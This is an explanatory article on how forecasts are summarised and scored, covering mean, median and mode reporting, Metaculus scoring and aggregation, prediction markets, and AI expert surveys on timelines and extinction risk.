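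A forecaster should also have used what she knew at the time, so the check has to hold within any group that an observer could have picked out in advance, such as people who forecast high incomes. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues multiply each error measure by facts known beforehand, including the forecast itself, and see whether the result still averages about zero. They run the same test on blends of the three checks. Each blend is a point in a triangle with the mean, median and mode at its corners, and they mark every point they can't reject based on the data.

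They applied it to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. The data contain 3,916 forecasts from 2,628 people, along with their actual earnings. Each p-value in the table is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if people were reporting that summary (the mean, median or mode). Researchers usually reject an explanation when its p-value is below 0.05.

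| Facts used in the test | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
| The forecast | 0.014 | below 0.001 | 0.768 |
| The forecast and current income | 0.031 | below 0.001 | 0.970 |

When the test includes the forecast, it rejects everything except the mode and blends very close to it. This agrees with the laboratory evidence. A plausible reason is that many employees' most likely income in four months is their current income, and a small chance of a promotion or a layoff moves the mean without moving the mode.

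The finding is weaker than the p-values suggest, though. The test for the mode needs far more data than those for the mean and median to detect a given mistake, which may be part of why it didn't reject the mode here. Dimitriadis and colleagues did reject the mode in other data. The main test also assumes that everyone in the survey reports the same summary. When Dimitriadis and colleagues divided people by income and age, no summary or blend fitted the forecasts of low earners under 40, who seem to make systematic errors. The forecasts of high earners fitted almost every blend except those near the median.

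Forecasts by the staff of the Federal Reserve Board gave the opposite result. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested 192 of the staff's forecasts of US economic growth in the next quarter, made between 1967 and 2015. Measured against the first and second official growth figures, the forecasts were consistent with the mean and numbers close to it, but not with the median or the mode. Measured against the latest revised figures, they were also consistent with the median. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the econometric models on which such forecasts rely almost always forecast the mean, but they also quote the economists Reifschneider and Tulip, who write that the staff's forecasts are "typically viewed as modal forecasts" within the Federal Reserve. If both accounts are right, the staff were forecasting the mean but calling it the mode.

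### When the data can't tell

The method needs skew to tell the mean, median and mode apart. If beliefs are symmetric with a single peak, one forecast passes all three checks, and the whole triangle correctly stays marked because the data can't separate them. Dimitriadis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and found a real case in exchange rates. Over 5,265 trading days, each day's rate between the dollar and the euro, used as a forecast of the next day's, fit the mean, the median, the mode and every blend of them.

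Slight skew is nearly as unhelpful. Suppose the forecaster in the lognormal example had a σ of 0.1 instead of 1. Her mode would be 4.95 years and her mean 5.03, a difference of about four weeks. If she reported medians instead of means, her errors would average 0.025 years instead of zero, while a typical error would be about half a year. An observer would need about 1,600 forecasts for that gap to be twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. With a σ of 1, about 45 would be enough, since the gap is then 3.2 years and the typical error about 11.

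When a forecast distribution is only slightly skewed, its mean, median and mode are close together, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster reports. The choice matters most when the skew is strong, and then a modest number of outcomes is usually enough to tell which one forecasters reported. AI timelines are strongly skewed, but few of the milestones have arrived, so there are few outcomes to check.

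### Central banks that say which number they publish

Some institutions tell readers which number they are giving. The Bank of England's quarterly *Inflation Report* gave the mean, median and mode as separate forecasts for growth and for inflation, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note. Readers who see a mean for inflation above the mode learn that the Bank thinks a large overshoot is more likely than an equally large undershoot, which they couldn't learn from either number alone.

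The US Federal Reserve asks each of its policymakers for the most likely outcome for growth, unemployment and inflation, and newspapers usually quote the median of the answers, which is a median of modes. Because this median is taken across policymakers, inflation doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of exceeding it. If every policymaker thinks inflation is more likely to be above their mode than below it, the published median will probably be too low, even if they are all well informed.

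### From urns to AI experts

In an urn experiment the belief is printed on the screen, so any difference between it and the report must arise in the reporting. The experiments are therefore good evidence only about how people turn a belief into a reported number. They establish that payment figures can distort the report of someone who knows the right answer, and that people asked for a "guess" usually give a number near the mode. An AI researcher who names a year also has to turn a belief into a number, and her expertise doesn't remove that step.

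She also has to form the belief, and urn experiments don't show how she does that. She may have no distribution in mind until somebody asks for one, and if she builds it by multiplying uncertain factors, the results of Ensthaler and colleagues suggest that she will understate its skew. Peterson and Miller's participants learned from one outcome after another, while she may wait ten years for a single one. Her skill with numbers should help if a question names the median, so students' results in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how well AI experts answer surveys that spell out a 50% chance. The experiments give no reason to expect that skill to matter when the question is only "when do you think it will happen?"

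Many AI experts also help bring about what they forecast. Palfrey and Wang used game records from an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter in which the players forecast their opponents' moves for money. The players' forecasts had no significant correlation with what the opponents did. The students who only watched and forecast under a proper rule did better on the same moves. The players may have been distracted by playing, or may have reported beliefs that justified their own choices. Neither explanation applies directly to researchers at AI companies, but a payment rule that works for observers may not work for them.

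The test on forecast errors can't yet show which number AI experts give. It would need at least dozens of resolved forecasts of comparable milestones, and thousands to study the mode with any precision. For now, the most reliable way to find out is to ask an expert for the mean, median or mode by name, or for the chance that the milestone arrives by each of several dates.

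## What do forecasting sites score, and what do they show?

Online forecasting sites let users enter a full probability distribution over arrival dates, not just the chance of arrival by a few dates, and score the whole distribution once the outcome is known. Most readers look only at the single number shown above the curve, and the site chooses which number to show.

### Grading a whole curve

The log score needs only one change to work for curves. If a forecaster reports the density g and the outcome is y, her score is ln g(y), and higher is better. Suppose she believes the density f. Since ln u is never greater than u − 1, her expected gain from reporting g instead of f is

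E ln(g(Y)/f(Y)) ≤ E(g(Y)/f(Y)) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because averaging g/f over her beliefs gives an area under g, which can't exceed 1. Any curve other than f lowers her expected score.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, builds on the Brier score instead. A reported curve implies a probability, G(t), that the milestone arrives by any given date t. Each date therefore poses a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

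CRPS = ∫ (G(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

Lower scores are better. She minimizes each expected Brier score by setting G(t) to the probability she believes, so reporting her true distribution is best for every date. If she claims to be certain of a single date x, the CRPS equals the absolute error, |x − y|. In the lognormal example, the honest distribution has an expected CRPS of 4.3 years. Claiming certainty raises it to 5.6 years if she names the median, 6.3 if she names the mean and 6.6 if she names the mode.

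The log score and the CRPS treat near misses differently. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two forecasters who assign the same probability to the number of goals actually scored in a football match. Their log scores are equal, because the log score is "local" and ignores the rest of the distribution. The CRPS is "global", so the forecaster who put more weight on numbers far from the actual one gets a worse score. The CRPS also depends on the choice of axis, and gives late dates less weight if the judge adds up over log time instead of years. Changing the axis multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor, so the differences between their log scores stay the same.

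Neither rule favours the mean, the median or the mode. The best report in the example has a mean of 8.24 years, a median of 5 years and a mode of 1.84 years, and a site could switch its headline figure between them without changing anyone's score.

This depends on users being free to draw the curve they believe. Suppose a site offered only a bell curve of fixed width, which users could slide along the time axis. The log score would then be a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so users would do best to centre the curve on the mean of their beliefs. A restrictive entry form can therefore make a proper rule favour one summary when it otherwise would not.

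### How Metaculus grades and combines forecasts

On questions about a date or a quantity, the forecasting site Metaculus lets users combine up to five logistic distributions, which resemble bell curves with heavier tails, and choose the weight of each. The resulting forecast can be skewed or have two peaks.

Metaculus grades these curves by the log score of the density. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it first adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve to protect users from a score of minus infinity. On this scale, an even spread over the whole range has a height of about 1. Metaculus considered global scores when it revised its system, but kept the local log score after a survey of users showed no strong preference. It prefers the log score to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

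A date question normally resolves to a specific date, and each user's score depends on the height of her curve at that date. If the question asks only for a month, Metaculus uses the middle of the month. Many questions have an open upper bound, so users can put probability on dates beyond the end of the range. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved beyond its bound, as "after March 29, 2022". In such cases, Metaculus grades the total probability beyond the bound as a yes-or-no forecast. A user who gave that region 30% gets the same score whether she was thinking of the following month or of "never".

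Users can update their forecasts at any time, and the site averages each user's score over the period from the question's opening to its scheduled close. If the event happens early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Without this rule, a user asked whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering it later, because the question can end early only with a "yes".

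The rule pulls scores toward zero when a very long question resolves early. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and is scheduled to close in December 2199. If the system arrives in late 2030, the ten years of live forecasts will make up less than 6% of that period, and zeros will fill the rest. A user who wants points therefore has little reason to keep her forecast up to date, even though this is one of the most quoted questions in AI forecasting.

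Metaculus combines users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In its example of a yes-or-no question, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the third user had said 1%. Metaculus says the design is meant to respond to big changes of opinion but be "fairly insensitive to outliers". The calculation leaves out bots by default, although *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans in contests such as the Metaculus Cup.

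Forecasts of a date or a quantity use a second median. The community forecast is a curve, and the headline number is the median of that curve, shown with the 25% and 75% quantiles. The first median, used to combine users' forecasts, limits the influence of unusual users. The second summarizes the result for readers, so a site could keep the first and print a different summary.

### The AGI dates

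Two long-running questions ask when somebody will announce a general AI system. The harder one requires a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks about a less demanding system. The latest row below comes from Metaculus in the second half of 2026, and the June figures come from an earlier Metaculus listing. The brackets show the 25% and 75% quantiles.

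| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

Metaculus doesn't publish a mode, and quantiles alone can't locate one, but they can suggest roughly where it lies. In the latest forecast for general AI, the first quarter of the probability covers roughly a year and a half, if users have put little probability on dates already past. The second quarter covers 2.6 years and the third about six. The average density therefore falls from around 16% per year to 10% and then 4%. If the curve has a single peak, it probably lies before the spring of 2028 or not long after, more than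 two years earlier than the headline date.

The mean is even harder to find. In early 2025 the community gave a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199, where the range ends. Those dates add at least three years to the mean wait and could add any amount more, because nobody has said how far past 2199 they fall.

### The monkeypox headline

The choice of headline number matters in a different way when the forecast is a count of people harmed. During the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, Metaculus asked how many infections there would be worldwide that year. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post written while the question was open, reports a headline forecast of 248,000, based on 817 predictions by 203 users. The writer wanted to know how many infections to expect on average, and used a spreadsheet to calculate the mean from the published curve.

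| Summary of the community curve | Infections |
|---|---|
| Median (the headline) | 248,000 |
| Mean, following the curve to its 95% quantile | 1,729,000 |
| Mean, following the curve to its 99% quantile | 4,695,000 |
| 90% quantile | 4,950,000 |

The first mean is seven times the headline, and the second is nearly nineteen times the headline. For deaths, the headline was 541 and the mean was about 2,316.

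The gap between the two means comes from a part of the curve that users probably hardly considered. Users entered quartiles, and the writer gives the example of a user whose quartiles are 743,000 and 15 million, but whose curve has a mean nearly twice the higher figure. A logistic distribution on a logarithmic axis has an infinite mean if its upper quartile is at least nine times its lower one, unless the range has an upper limit. This user's upper quartile is about 20 times her lower one, so her mean depends on that limit, which she didn't choose.

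The scoring rule gives a forecaster little reason to focus on the tail. If she believes there is a 1% chance of more than 500 million infections but reports 0.1%, her expected log score falls by 0.014, about as much as if she gave a fair coin a 58% chance of heads. Her mean falls by at least 4.5 million infections.

Other snapshots of the same question also imply a mean far above the headline forecast. In June 2022, *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported a headline forecast of 17,000 cases and a 2% chance of more than 500 million, which alone implies a mean of at least 10 million. Near the end of the year, Metaculus' *How many human infections of monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred* had a median of 104,000 and still gave a 0.3% chance of more than 500 million, so the mean was at least 1.5 million.

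The outcome was much closer to the medians. Metaculus' *What will be the worldwide number of confirmed monkeypox (mpox) infections* gives the year's final count of confirmed infections as 83,800, though the earlier question asked for estimated infections, which include undiagnosed cases. One mild outcome is weak evidence against the larger means, because the curve gave a better than even chance of a result below 1.7 million.

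### Should the headline be a median?

*Mantic Monday* asked whether the 2% reflected a real belief or came from a few people entering very large numbers. Medians are usually preferred because a few extreme forecasts can distort an average. If 4% of users predict 100 times as many infections as everybody else, the average prediction is about five times the ordinary user's, while the median barely moves. *Metaculus and medians* accepts that a respectable site has good reason to avoid headlines produced by a few extreme forecasts.

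The writer replies that a planner needs the expected harm, just as she needs the mean probability when deciding whether to pay for a precaution against catastrophe. If each infection costs society $100, the headline forecast of 248,000 infections implies a loss of $25 million, while the lower of the two means implies $173 million. The writer adds that if the community believes there is a 5% chance of 15 million infections, a headline forecast meant for planning should be at least 750,000.

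In a hypothetical example from the comments, people believe there is a 40% chance that unaligned AI kills everyone and a 60% chance that it kills one person. The mean is 3.2 billion deaths, but the site in the example reports 9,200, which is roughly the geometric mean. The median would be worse, at one death, and would jump to eight billion if the 40% became 51%.

The people in that discussion did agree about dates. One called a mean "silly" for the arrival of weakly general AI, and the writer replied that the median matters much more than the mean for such dates, though the tails matter too. Apart from the problem that a milestone may never arrive, its harm or benefit doesn't grow in proportion to its date. A wait of 200 years instead of 100 makes little difference to anyone planning now, but it moves the mean as much as a delay from next year to the next century.

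For counts of victims, the planners have the better argument about which quantity matters, but the monkeypox curve was a poor way to estimate it. The curve's mean nearly triples when the calculation extends to the 99% quantile instead of stopping at the 95% quantile, so it mostly reflects the default shape of the tail. The writer suggests printing the mean next to the median, or scoring people directly on their estimates of the mean. Printing the chances of exceeding one million, ten million and 100 million infections would also help, because users could see what their forecasts implied and correct them.

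### Markets on "by year X"

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. *Forecasting AGI* describes a set of these markets on Manifold, a play-money site, where a user called RemNi asked, for each coming year, whether AGI would arrive before that year. Together, the prices form a cumulative distribution. If traders held the beliefs in the lognormal example, contracts for arrival within one, two, three, five and ten years would trade at about 5, 18, 30, 50 and 76 cents.

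The median in such a list is the year in which the price passes 50 cents, and the mode, or most likely year, is the one with the biggest rise in price, here the second. The mean wait, with part-years rounded up, is the sum of the prices of "no" over all years from today onwards. That sum needs a market for every future year, so in practice a reader can get only a median and perhaps a mode from the list.

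Trading keeps the list consistent. If "before 2029" cost 40 cents and "before 2030" only 38, a trader could buy "no" on the first for 60 cents and "yes" on the second for 38. At least one of the two must pay $1, so she would make a sure profit of at least two cents. Trading does less to correct small probabilities of distant events. Somebody certain that a milestone won't arrive within ten years could buy "no" at 95 cents, but would earn only five cents after waiting ten years, so "yes" may stay at five cents even if few people think the milestone is that likely.

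Markets can also reward a mean directly. A contract that pays one cent per thousand infections is worth the mean number of infections, and *Metaculus and medians* recommends this kind of trading because it makes people pay attention to the tail. In spring 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question with a range ending in 2100, displayed an "expected" date, or mean, of 2036. The Metaculus headline that June was a median, February 2033. A lognormal fitted to the Metaculus median and quartiles has a mean of about 2039, if dates after 2100 count as 2100. By this estimate, Manifold's mean was earlier than Metaculus's, even though its headline date was three years later.

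### When only the top places win

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report what she believes if she wants the best expected score. Many contests instead give the prize to whoever has the best total score, a method that *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls "Simple Max". Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones she believes.

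In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her only rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

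Contestants act on this. Kaggle, a data-science competition site, runs a yearly contest to predict US college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

For arrival dates, the same incentive favours narrow curves. Suppose 20 rivals all submit the honest lognormal and the judge breaks ties at random. A forecaster who submits it too has a 1 in 21 chance of winning. If she puts nearly all her probability in the most likely two-year window, her density there is about 0.5 per year, while the others' is at most 0.13. She wins whenever the milestone falls in that window, which has a 25% chance. With the prize, a rule that rewards the whole distribution works almost like a hit-or-miss score, and the median of her curve moves from 5 years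 to near 2.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy in a contest that picks its winner without chance. Such a contest has finitely many results, but a forecaster has infinitely many reports to choose from, so some reports must do equally well. They propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the judge shifts that chance toward the better scorer by half the difference between their Brier scores. The forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%. But the better forecaster wins one such lottery only slightly more often than the worse one. For independent events, they propose running a lottery on each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events, this almost certainly picks the best forecaster.

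Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money among users in proportion to the square of their total Peer scores, with nothing for users whose total is negative. The Peer score measures how far a user's log scores beat other users' on average. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The condition matters because a more variable total has a higher average square, so squaring rewards risk as well as skill. Suppose a user expects 3 points per question with a standard deviation of 30. Over ten questions, her expected squared total is 900 from skill and 9,000 from luck, and she might gain by exaggerating. Over a thousand questions, it is 9 million from skill and 900,000 from luck, and exaggerating would lower her expected prize.

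## What do expert surveys on AI elicit?

Users of forecasting sites can expect a score once a question resolves. Surveys of AI experts mostly ask about events that may be decades away, or about disasters that would prevent any payout, so the organisers can't pay for accuracy. AI Impacts, a research group that runs one of the largest survey series, offered participants $50 regardless of their answers. Without a scoring rule, the reported number depends on how the question is worded and how the organisers combine the answers.

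AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published results, in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The published forecasts are therefore three years old and predate most of today's AI systems.

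### Two ways to ask for a date

The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half the participants gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

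The first format asks for three quantiles of a person's belief distribution, and the second asks for three points on the cumulative probability curve. Both requests are precise, so participants don't have to guess what a "best guess" means, as they did in the laboratory. Anyone with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve in either format. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers:

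| Question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

Researchers who were asked for a date put the 50% point 20 years away. Those who were asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve fitting, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. People may treat the values in a question as hints about what is reasonable, as they did with the intervals in Eyting and Schmidt's experiment, but the survey can't show whether that causes the gap.

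The median answers are more usable than the means. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of the milestone was 1,310, because a few people entered enormous numbers. For a similar question about occupations, the mean was 784,000 years. Some of these entries may be attempts to say "never". A researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the milestone will never arrive cannot truthfully give a finite number of years until a 90% chance.

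### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the two formats, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each participant's three answers. Two parameters usually can't match three points exactly, so they chose the parameter values that minimised the squared differences between the participant's probabilities and the curve's.

Adamczewski found that some of the fitted curves matched two of the three points but missed the third. One participant had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Under squared error, this is a miss of only ten percentage points, but the odds are wrong by a factor of 777. Adamczewski tried a log loss, which penalizes such misses more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much,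 because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The gamma distribution adds another assumption. Its cumulative probability always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that the event might never happen. Participants entered only numbers and didn't see the curves that the analysts fitted to their answers.

### All tasks or all occupations

A separate group of participants answered questions about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts were very different:

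| Milestone | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to two other differences between the questions. People answering the question about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out some causes of delay. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that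 would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a very hard case first may have led people to give later dates.

For the survey's third estimate, participants said what share of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered while they worked in it. Extrapolating that rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

Most readers see only one of the 2023 survey's two main dates, which are for tasks and for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that quoted at least one of these dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists 2047, the date for tasks, as a key finding, though it adds that other framings produce substantially different results.

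Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions with equal weight and publish several points on the curve: a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from choosing whichever date suits them. But neither group gave 2073 as its answer, and that date is of little use to someone who thinks the two questions measure different things. Adamczewski concedes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on the wording of the question.

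Comparisons over time are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so researchers changed their minds in the same direction under both wordings.

### One curve from many experts

Suppose three experts have lognormal beliefs with a σ of 1, as in the earlier example, but with medians of 5, 10 and 80 years. An analyst can combine these beliefs in at least three ways. She can take the median or the average of their probabilities for each date, or the average of their dates for each probability.

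| | 10% chance by year | 50% chance by year | 90% chance by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1.4 | 5 | 18 |
| Expert B | 2.8 | 10 | 36 |
| Expert C | 22 | 80 | 288 |
| Median of the three | 2.8 | 10 | 36 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2.4 | 13.6 | 137 |
| Average of their dates | 8.8 | 31.7 | 114 |

All three headline dates are "50%" dates, yet the last is more than three times as far away as the first. If expert C's median were 800 years instead of 80, the median of the three would stay at 10 years, but the average of their dates would jump to 272 years. The average of their probabilities would reach 50% at 14.5 years, only slightly later than before, but wouldn't reach 90% for about 1,350 years.

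AI Impacts averages probabilities. In the real data, as in the example, this gives a wider curve than taking the median does, with higher chances at early dates and lower ones at late dates. By Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged curve for all occupations reaches 80% only in 2843, because many researchers give a low chance even to distant dates.

Averaging probabilities suits somebody who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that the mean suited the forecaster with three models of catastrophe. It also has a guarantee under the Brier score. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the experts' probabilities for an event, then

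score of the average = average of the scores − variance of the q's.

Lower scores are better, so the averaged forecast always does at least as well as the experts do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. The median has no such guarantee, but it is useful for describing the expert in the middle. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether it is taken across dates or across probabilities, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for risk estimates, wasn't an option because so many researchers give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% that the result collapses to one or the other.

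The experts disagree widely, whichever average is used to summarize their answers. For the two questions combined, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near 100%. A median between two such clusters is close to almost no one's answer, and a modest shift in opinion could move it from one cluster to the other.

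### Percentages for extinction

The same survey asked participants to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each answer is already one person's overall probability, so the choice between mean and median is only about how to combine different people's answers. That choice also affects the apparent trend in concern. The mean fell by more than a third, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median had stayed at 5% since 2016.

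Participants also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first was about future AI advances causing it, the second was about humans' inability to control AI causing it, and the third added a limit of 100 years to the first. The shares who said at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41%, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second question describes one route to the disaster in the first, so its probability can't be higher, but its median was twice as high. People tend to give round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points in the share who said at least 10% was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

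In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, published an experiment in which a different wording had a far larger effect. Participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those given as ordinary percentages.

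Grace replies that this result has appeared only once, and that somebody who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair answer to the charge that 5% is a rounding error, but it doesn't establish that people would still believe 5% after considering the alternatives. The lightning example may also have pulled answers down. Another common objection, that worried researchers were more likely to take part, is weaker. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, but respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%.

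### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Each forecaster predicts other forecasters' answers, typically a group's median, and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organisers can pay as soon as the group has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, but expects other people to be less worried. She gives a 40% chance that the group's median will be 1%, a 40% chance that it will be 3% and a 20% chance that it will be 10%. Her best report is the mean of this distribution, 3.6%, if the judge uses squared error, and its median, 3%, if the judge uses absolute error. Her own 20% matters only if it affects what she expects the others to say.

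The argument for the method is that the truth may be the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If every forecaster expects the rest to try to be accurate, each can best predict their answers by trying to be accurate too. But if everyone expects the others to give a respectable-sounding 1%, reporting 1% earns the best score, regardless of the evidence.

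In their first experiment, Karger and colleagues used questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those working under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring works for questions on which forecasters share a lot of relevant information, but weaker evidence that it works for human extinction, where experts disagree about which information is relevant. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend measures such as reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

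The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and biological risk, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Their median forecasts for AI were as follows, where a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people:

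| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For risks of all kinds, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians for extinction by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

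The institute focuses on medians, and the choice matters a lot with groups this small. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so one who said 90% would raise the group's mean by about three percentage points, as much as the median of 3%. Grace and colleagues quote a wide 95% confidence interval for that median, from 0.49% to 10%. The 3% also isn't directly comparable with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, which has no deadline for most participants and counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

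A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest probabilities of AI disaster, and suggests that this may count in favour of low estimates. It could, if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But a group's median is also easier to guess for someone who shares the group's views, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters, who gave low probabilities.

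Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved, so the forecasts can be checked more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses 38 of these questions and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. That counts against the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI, though a forecaster could be wrong about test scores and still right about extinction.

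### The 23% chance that wasn't one

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced this survey, known as LEAP. One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer by itself and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a "23% chance" and the slow scenario 28%.

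The participants had not given those probabilities. They had forecast what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. An expected share of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

| Chance of very fast progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
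| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

The third forecaster is certain that progress won't be very fast, and expects only 23% of the panel to disagree. A scoring rule wouldn't tell the three apart. The organisers could hold the vote in 2030 and pay the forecasters by squared error, but that would reward all three for saying 23%.

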